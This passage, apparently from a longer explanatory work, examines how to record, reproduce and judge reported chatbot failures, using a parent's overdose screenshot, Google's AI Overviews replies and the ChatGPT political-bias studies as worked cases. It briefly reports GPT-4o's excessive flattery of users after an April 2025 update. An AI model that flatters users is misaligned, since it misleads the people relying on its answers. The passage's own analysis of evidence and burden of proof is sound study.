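The researchers built their own form, FLARE-AI, which has six required fields and shows further questions only where they apply. A reporter can send the completed form to several developers and incident databases at once, or download it. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which exposed unclear terms and missing "unknown" options. The study did not measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

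### Why did 118 documented bugs fail to reappear?

A good record does not guarantee a successful reproduction. *AIFaultBench* covers 770 bugs from 105 software projects, including tools for training models and programs built on language models. The researchers spent up to three hours trying to reproduce each bug. They succeeded with 652, or 84.7%, and failed with 118:

| Reason for failure | Bugs |
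|---|---|
| The researchers lacked the necessary hardware, operating system, software build, data, network resource or credentials | 46 |
| The bug did not appear in the recorded version of the code, or version changes or randomness interfered | 72 |

These were software faults such as crashes and wrong numerical results, not bad answers from chatbots. The researchers also selected reports that included more than half of the useful details, such as reproduction steps and error messages, and that described bugs developers had already fixed, so the success rate for ordinary bug reports is probably lower. It is probably lower still for chatbot failures, because testers cannot download last month's ChatGPT the way they can usually download a public project's old code.

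In the 46 blocked cases, the record may be complete but the tester lacks something it lists, as when a chatbot report names a snapshot the tester can no longer use. The other 72 are harder to interpret because *AIFaultBench* does not give separate totals for bugs that did not appear and those affected by version changes or randomness.

The researchers also kept the commands, outcomes and reasons for failure from unsuccessful attempts, so the next investigator can see what they tried. The three readers should do the same, because "It worked for me" gives a later tester nothing to compare with the parent's record.

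### Which kinds of evidence last?

| Evidence | What it supports | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | An answer appeared on a screen, if nobody edited the page or the image | As long as someone keeps the file |
| Screen recording | The same, more convincingly if the user reloads the page and scrolls through the whole chat | As long as someone keeps the file |
| Shared link | The provider stored this conversation | Until the user deletes the link, the chat or the account |
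| Data export | The provider's copy of the conversation, if nobody edited the file | As long as someone keeps the file |
| Raw API response | The model name, time and other details that the provider returned, if nobody edited the file | As long as someone keeps the file |
| Web archive | An independent organization found this content at a public address on a certain date | Often for years, unless the archive removes the page |
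| Cryptographic hash with a timestamp | A file existed in exactly this form by a certain date | As long as the file and the timestamp both survive |

A shared link is the best of these records against an accusation of forgery, but it can disappear or change. OpenAI deletes the link to a ChatGPT conversation when the user deletes the conversation or their account. Links from company workspaces open only for eligible members of the same workspace, and they can include messages that the user adds later. An investigator who receives a link should immediately continue the conversation, because ChatGPT then creates a private copy in the investigator's account that remains after the user deletes the original link.

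OpenAI's export includes the user's custom instructions, which are missing from the link. The parent should request the export soon after the failure, before changing any instructions.

Web archives can preserve the provider's documentation as well as public conversations. Abraham and Bucknall used Internet Archive copies from four dates over the previous year to reconstruct pages that providers had since changed. For each score in their study, they saved the page's address, the date of access and the exact passage. A tester can do the same with the provider's release notes and published system prompt. Chat pages often load their text only after the page opens, so the tester should check that an archived copy displays the conversation.

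A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different one. The parent can post the code publicly or send it to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the date. If the parent does this on 3 March and releases the conversation in June, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text has not changed since March.

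The hash cannot show that the conversation was genuine on 3 March, because a forger can timestamp a fake. It works best alongside a shared link, which connects the text to the provider. If the link disappears, the hash still lets people detect changes to saved copies.

### What happens when a model retires?

Even a perfect record has limited use if nobody can run the model. Some of the experiments described earlier can no longer be repeated through the developers' ordinary APIs. The dates come from Anthropic and OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

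| Earlier finding | Model | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's changed answers about prime numbers | gpt-4-0314 (March 2023) | 26 March 2026 |
| The same | gpt-4-0613 (June 2023) | 23 October 2026 |
| ChatGPT-5's reversal on conversations about delusions | gpt-5-chat-latest | 23 July 2026 |
| Refusals on Claude's website but not through the API | claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 August 2026 |

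After a model is retired, researchers can still analyze its saved answers, but they cannot ask it new questions. If OpenAI had retired the two GPT-4 snapshots sooner, Narayanan and Kapoor could not have run their test with composite numbers. The prompt-swap test suggested for Claude Opus 4.1 is no longer possible through Anthropic's API, though another host may still offer the model.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months for generally available models and three for variants such as those that follow ChatGPT, but may give only about two weeks for previews. A tester with an unresolved report should use the notice period to measure the failure rate and run a variant test.

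Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The company says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Preserving the weights is much cheaper and leaves open the possibility of running an old model again.

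Preservation does not give outsiders access, however. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparisons, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". Its one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model's shutdown. Neither company's retirement policy gives researchers a general right to use old models.

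OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In July, a coalition asked the company to release the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October, according to the Chinese-language article *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026). Even if OpenAI released those weights, researchers could not use them to check reports of GPT-4o's excessive flattery in late April 2025, because that behaviour came from a later update.

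Saved weights are also only part of the system. Anthropic's promise covers the trained models and records of its interviews with them before retirement, but does not mention the filters, routing software or unpublished instructions used with them. If one of those parts caused the parent's overdose answer, running the old weights alone might never reproduce it.

Open models offer better protection because anyone who downloads the weights can keep them, whatever the developer later decides. Publishing a hash of the files lets other testers confirm that they have the same copy. The tester should also save the software and record the conversation format and numerical precision. *AIFaultBench* points out that deleted code and unavailable packages can prevent people from rebuilding an old setup.

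Large models need expensive hardware, so many testers have to use a hosting company. The best choice is a host such as Replicate, which identifies versions by hashes of this kind. However, old versions remain available only as long as the company keeps them, so a private copy is still the safest option.

### Why start before anything goes wrong?

A record that begins with a failure contains little evidence of how the chatbot behaved earlier. Stella Laurenzo could document the change in Claude Code because the older sessions still existed. An organization that relies on a chatbot, such as a pharmacy or a newspaper, can create a similar baseline by running a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals.

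The prompts should cover the questions that matter most to the organization, along with a few simple controls. Staff should send them through the same product everyone else uses and save the complete answers, since a later report may concern something nobody thought to score.

Suppose a pharmacy asks the model about the fever medicine 20 times a week, and for eight weeks no answer contains an overdose. By the rule of three, the failure rate then was probably below about 1.9%. In the ninth week a parent complains, and 4 of the next 20 answers contain an overdose. If nothing had changed, the chance of all four failures falling in the final week would be about 1 in 9,000. This is strong evidence that something changed, but the weekly tests don't show what.

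The organization should keep its own copies of the prompts and answers. OpenAI scheduled a shutdown on 30 November 2026 for both its Evals platform, which is used to test models, and its store of reusable prompts. A tester who kept the only copy there could have lost the baseline along with the old models.

### Privacy, illegal content and effort

The most convincing evidence can expose private facts. OpenAI advises users not to put health information in shared content, but the parent's conversation is about a child's health. Anyone who has a link shared from a personal account can open or forward it, and deleting the link does not remove copies that other people have saved. The parent can publish an edited version that omits the child's name but keeps the age, weight and medicine, which affect the dose. An investigator may need to see the original privately, since even small edits change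 the prompt. The two versions have different hashes, so the parent should timestamp both.

Some evidence is illegal to keep. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting sexual images of children can be a crime, even when the purpose is to report the system that made them. Few of the reporting systems they examined give guidance on this. Child-safety organizations recommended sending the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, with clear guidance on what to submit. A separate report to the AI flaw system could then identify the model without including the image or other sensitive material. Nobody should repeat the prompt to measure a failure rate, because each successful attempt could create another illegal image.

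For most failures, the main burden of recording is the effort it takes. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that long forms would discourage reports, while developers wanted more detail. A parent with a feverish child will not fill in eleven rows, and should first check the dose with a pharmacist or doctor. Afterwards, the parent can copy the conversation, note the time and the product, and keep the chat. Next, the parent can save the memory list and any retrieved pages, because they may soon change.

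Providers could automate much of the remaining work. A report button could attach the session identifier and give the user a receipt showing the snapshot, time, country and active tools. The parent would then only have to explain why the answer was wrong.

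## What does a failed replication refute?

Suppose a tester makes hundreds of attempts and keeps complete records, but the overdose never appears. The parent's screenshot supports at least five claims, and this result may count against some of them and not others.

| Claim | In the parent's case | What a failed replication on today's system adds |
|---|---|---|
| The output occurred | The chatbot gave this answer on 3 March | Little |
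| The system was prone to it then | Other parents could have got the same answer that week | Little, unless the system has stayed the same |
| The system is prone to it now | A parent who asks today could get it | Strong evidence against, given enough attempts under matching conditions |
| It happens often | Many parents get it | An upper limit on today's rate, by the rule of three |
| The alleged cause is right | The model kept calculating for syrup after the correction to drops | Evidence against, if the attempts included the correction and the system has stayed the same |

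These claims can be true or false independently. A system with a failure rate of one in a million can still give one parent the wrong dose, and a system that was dangerous in March can be safe in June. The commenters who accused the parent of forgery treated evidence about the present system as proof that the parent never received the answer.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much a failed replication should change the probability of each explanation. Suppose that before testing, the tester gives a 40% probability that the failure was real and still occurs in 5% of runs, 40% that it was real but the system has since changed and no longer fails this way, and 20% that it never happened and the system doesn't fail this way.

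The tester then makes 30 attempts and sees no overdose. If the failure persists, this had a probability of 0.95^30, or 21%. Under the other two possibilities it was certain. The theorem multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the result, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

$$P(\text{persists}\mid 30\text{ passes}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.95^{30}}{0.4 \times 0.95^{30} + 0.4 + 0.2} \approx 0.13$$

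| Possibility | Before testing | After 30 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, and persists at a 5% rate | 40% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Real, but the system has changed | 40% | 58% | 66% |
| Never happened | 20% | 29% | 33% |

Persistence is now doubtful, but the probability that the parent really got the answer has fallen only from 80% to 71%. More attempts cannot lower it below 67%. Every attempt would pass under either "changed" or "never happened", so those two explanations stay in their original ratio of two to one even when the tester has almost ruled out persistence.

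The conclusion depends heavily on the 40% probability given to a change in the system, so the tester should base that figure on evidence, such as a release note or an alarm from a public tracker. If the tester had given a change only 10% and persistence 70%, the same 30 passes would have lowered the probability that the failure was real from 80% to 56%.

### What a log or an old snapshot changes

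A verified log, such as the conversation on the provider's own site, rules out the third possibility. It shows that the parent got the answer, and no number of passes can refute that. The 30 attempts are then evidence only about whether the failure persists, and they lower the probability that it does from 50% to 18%.

If the tester can still access the snapshot, that rules out the second possibility instead. If the tester can also restore the original context and instructions, a real failure should still appear at its old rate. The table shows the probability that the failure was real, starting from 80% in every row except the one with a log.

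| What the tester has | After 30 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Today's system only | 71% | 67% |
| A verified log | 100% | 100% |
| The old snapshot, if the failure rate was 5% | 46% | 2% |
| The old snapshot, if the failure rate was 0.5% | 77% | 71% |

A hundred passes on the old snapshot can make it likely that the reported failure was forged, but only if a real failure would have been fairly common. If it happened in only 0.5% of runs, a hundred passes are weak evidence of forgery. A tester who has both the snapshot and a log and still sees no failures should conclude that the failure is rare or that the test left out something that mattered.

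### Google's replies about AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google combined several of these claims in its statements about its AI-written search summaries. When the absurd answers began to spread, the company told the BBC that they were "isolated examples". That is a claim about frequency, and it could be true even if every screenshot was real. In a longer statement, printed by 9to5Google, the company mentioned "examples that were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". A doctored screenshot shows an answer that never occurred, but an answer that Google's staff could not reproduce may have occurred and then stopped. Google did not say there which examples were doctored and which it had been unable to reproduce.

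Google probably caused some of the failed replications itself. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* cites a report in The Verge that the company was manually removing embarrassing answers after users posted them. GZERO's reporter also received a false summary claiming that dogs had played in the National Football League.

Google was more careful about some examples in the blog post that followed on 30 May. It confirmed that its summaries had answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" and attributed the answer to the scarcity of serious pages about eating rocks and to a satirical article on the subject that a geological software company had republished. It added that practically nobody had searched for this before the screenshots spread, and pointed readers to its public search statistics. Google therefore accepted that the output occurred and disputed only how often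 people would see it.

The company made a much stronger claim when it denied that the most dangerous answers, such as the one about dogs in cars, had ever appeared. Only records of past answers could establish this, and the company's post included none. The searches the company invited readers to run could test only the repaired system. By the reasoning in the worked example, a reader who saw nothing wrong should have believed the denial only slightly more than before.

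Google also reported in the post that it had found content violating its policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. This figure covers harmful or obscene content, not all errors, so a wrong answer about cooking might not count. A question typed by thousands of people apparently counts once, because the rate is based on unique queries.

### Did ChatGPT favour the Democrats?

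In a dispute over ChatGPT's politics, the second group of researchers got a different result, but they had changed the model and the prompt, so they left much of the first result unrefuted. *More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) gave the model 62 statements from the Political Compass, an online political questionnaire, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". The model had to agree or disagree with each, first as itself and then as an average Democrat or Republican would. The researchers did this 100 times, shuffling the statements each time, and averaged the answers.

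The model's own answers correlated at 0.96 with those it gave as a Democrat and at −0.12 with those it gave as a Republican. (A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) On questions with no political content, its own answers matched both characters about equally well, as they should if the method works. Motoki and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT has a "significant and systematic political bias" towards the Democrats.

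Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had also re-examined the claim that GPT-4 was getting worse, put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT. They described the results in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*

| | Motoki and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Model | text-davinci-003, through the API | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in ChatGPT |
| Prompt | Dozens of statements at once, four permitted answers, no explanations | A direct request for the chatbot's opinion |
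| Refusals | None | GPT-4 refused 52 of 62 times, GPT-3.5 33 of 62 |

The original study used an older model than those in ChatGPT, although the University of East Anglia said it used version 3.5 of ChatGPT. The prompt also mattered. When Narayanan and Kapoor made ChatGPT choose from a list of options, both versions gave a direct answer about 80% of the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's test is good evidence against one reading of the original paper, that ChatGPT would readily share partisan opinions with anyone who asked. It does not refute the finding that text-davinci-003 gave Democratic answers to the original prompt, because they used neither that model nor that prompt. The refusal counts also do not show whether the remaining answers leaned left or right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that ChatGPT may express liberal views to its users, and argue only that the paper provides little evidence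 of it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *ChatGPT Would Vote Democrat, New Study Finds* also rejects the paper's conclusions but adds that other analyses have found a similar bias.

Colin Fraser raised a more damaging objection using the original prompt, which always asked for the Democrat's answer before the Republican's. When Fraser reversed the order, the model's own answers agreed with the Republican's most of the time, according to AI Snake Oil. If so, the correlation came largely from the layout of the prompt. Shuffling the statements 100 times could not have revealed this, because the two parties stayed in the same order in every round.

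The researchers' next study, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), was easier to check because it named a fixed snapshot, gpt-4-0314, and a temperature of 1. It compared the model's answers with real survey answers. When the model answered as an average American, it was closer to left-wing Americans than the actual average was. The lean in its freely written paragraphs varied by theme and was to the right on American military supremacy. Anyone could have repeated the study on the same model until OpenAI retired the snapshot in March 2026. The paper still uses "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4" interchangeably, so a test of the chat product could again have given a different answer without refuting the result.

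### The experimenter's regress

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the two researchers had not run the right experiment, and the parent could say the same to the three readers. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has studied such exchanges since the 1970s. He followed the dispute over the physicist Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Most scientists came to think Weber's equipment was not sensitive enough.

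In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) summarizes a difficulty he calls the *experimenter's regress*. Experiments take skill that nobody can write down completely, so the only reliable way to know whether someone has done one properly is to see whether it gives the right result. But when scientists disagree about what the right result is, each side can dismiss the other's experiments as incompetent, and the argument can continue indefinitely. Collins argues that negative results alone did not defeat Weber's claims, and that certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

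Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, objected that scientists have rational ways to check an experiment without knowing the answer in advance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* explains, they can test the instruments on something they already understand and eliminate known sources of error. On a Cardiff University web page, Collins denies ever arguing that replication is impossible or that Weber's critics behaved irrationally.

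The regress fits chatbot disputes well at first. If the readers get the correct dose, the parent can always answer that they must have missed part of the context, and only a reproduced overdose would satisfy the parent. Franklin's remedy also applies. Before testing the parent's report, the tester can check the setup on a different failure that others have documented for the same version. If that failure appears at its usual rate, the setup probably reaches the right system, whether or not the tester reproduces the overdose.

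But a chatbot differs from gravitational waves in two ways. Weber's critics could assume that the waves, if they existed, would still exist the following year, so later negative results counted against him. A provider can remove a failure overnight, so later negative results count for less against the parent's report. The provider may also have logged the parent's conversation, whereas physicists had no such record to consult. A provider that kept the log is therefore in a better position to check the report than Weber's critics were to check his, although outsiders are in a worse one.

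The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a calculation by Brian Earp and David Trafimow that supports repeated testing. They imagine an admirer who thinks a scientist's result is 50 times more likely to be true than false. Each failed replication lowers these odds, because replications are more likely to fail if the result is false, and ten of them can reduce the odds to about 0.54 to 1. This works only while the thing under study stays the same. Once a provider has repaired the reported failure, the model is equally likely to pass another test whether the parent's report was true or false, so a pass doesn't change the odds.

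### When is a test a replication?

*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study in which a matching result would increase confidence in an earlier claim and a conflicting result would decrease it. The paper rejects the usual definition, which is repeating a procedure to see whether the result recurs. If researchers would count a success in favor of the claim but would not count a failure against it, they are testing how widely the claim applies.

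Testers can therefore ask, before they start, which of the five claims would become less credible if every attempt passed. Thirty passes lower the probability that the chatbot still gives overdoses from 40% to 13%, so the test is clearly a replication of that claim. They lower the probability that it gave one on 3 March from 80% to 71%, so under the definition the test is still a replication of that claim, but a weak one. Nosek and Errington accept that a failure and a success need not change confidence by the same amount.

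They also point out that nobody can repeat an earthquake or an election, and that replication tests a general claim by recreating the conditions that matter. The parent's screenshot records a single past event. Repeating the prompt can test whether a system of that kind recommends overdoses, but confirming that this event happened requires historical evidence, such as the conversation log.

One of their examples closely resembles a dispute over a chatbot. Otto Loewi won a Nobel Prize for an experiment on frogs' hearts which showed that nerves act through a chemical. Attempts to repeat it failed, including some of Loewi's own, until researchers realized that he had used winter frogs, whose hearts responded differently from those of summer frogs. The failures didn't refute the effect, but they helped researchers find a condition it depended on. A silent update can also change the conditions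 between two tests, but unlike winter frogs, an old version of ChatGPT may never be available again.

The frog story does not justify dismissing every failed replication. Nosek and Errington warn that people can discard any result they dislike if they decide whether a study was a proper replication only after seeing the result. A reporter does this by saying "they must have updated it" without evidence of an update, if the reporter would have accepted the same test had it reproduced the failure. Committing to the conditions in advance prevents this, and also stops a provider from dismissing any test that reproduces the failure as unrepresentative.

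### What a successful reproduction leaves open

If a tester saw the overdose too, that would show that the system can produce it, but the screenshot might still be fake. Someone who knows that chatbots make dosing errors could invent an example that the chatbot later happens to produce for a tester.

The worked example left out the possibility that the screenshot is fake but the system really does fail that way. Suppose the tester moves 2 of the 20 percentage points for "never happened" to this case, with a failure rate of 5%. If an overdose now appears, the only remaining possibilities are this case and a real failure that persists, so the probability that the report was genuine rises from 80% to 40/42, or 95%. But if the fault is so well known that half of all fakes would depict something the system really does, the result is 40/50, or 80%, the same as before the test. Reproducing a famous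 error, such as a miscounted letter, is therefore almost no evidence that a particular screenshot is real.

A later failure can also have a different cause from the original. Fortune (2024) reported in June, after Google's repairs, that AI Overviews still sometimes included advice to put glue on pizza. By then many web pages discussed the advice, so the later summary may have drawn on different pages than the original did.

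People can agree that a failure occurs without knowing what caused it. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes fact-checkers' searches for stills from misleading videos. For at least ten clips, the AI summaries missed the fakery or made other false claims. The summaries also changed from one search to the next. Google reproduced some of the errors but blamed the visual search results that the summaries relied on. Testing that explanation would require giving the summary software correct search results and seeing whether the errors stopped.

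### Who should have to prove what?

In most of these disputes, the evidence that could settle whether the model gave the reported answer is in the provider's logs, which outsiders cannot see. People disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when nobody produces that evidence.

The case for putting the burden of proof on the reporter is that an accusation needs evidence, and a fake report takes only a minute to make. A provider that had to disprove every report could spend all its time on hoaxes, and people could easily damage a competitor. The provider's logs also contain private conversations, and it may have deleted the relevant ones under its privacy rules. Even a thorough search of the remaining logs cannot always prove that an answer never appeared.

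The case for putting the burden of proof on the provider is that the provider controls everything the reporter would need to reproduce the failure. It can change the system without notice, retire the version that failed and keep the only complete record. If a failed replication were enough to refute a report, a company could discredit true complaints by fixing the fault before anyone tried to reproduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader form of this argument in AI Snake Oil. They say providers should publish transparency reports because outside researchers cannot see how people use chatbots, and so don't know which prompts would reveal real harm.

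Neither rule works for all five claims. The reporter should supply what a user can obtain, such as a shared link, the full conversation and the time. A provider that then calls the report false should search its logs and disclose what it searched, which model versions the search covered and how far back the records go. Privacy is a weak objection when the reporter consents to releasing their own conversation, and an independent auditor could inspect the other logs. A provider that has only rerun the prompt should describe its result as a failed replication and give the number of attempts.

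Only the provider knows how many people asked the same question, so it should publish a failure rate if it wants others to believe that a reported failure is isolated rather than common. Anyone who alleges a cause should have to support it, whether they are a user who suspects a hidden instruction or a company that blames its search results.

Google's silence about a complaint is not evidence for either side. Under its policy of not commenting on individual removals, quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, the company would stay silent whether the complaint was true or false. If a provider routinely published logs that cleared it, its refusal to do so in one case would be a reason to believe the reporter.
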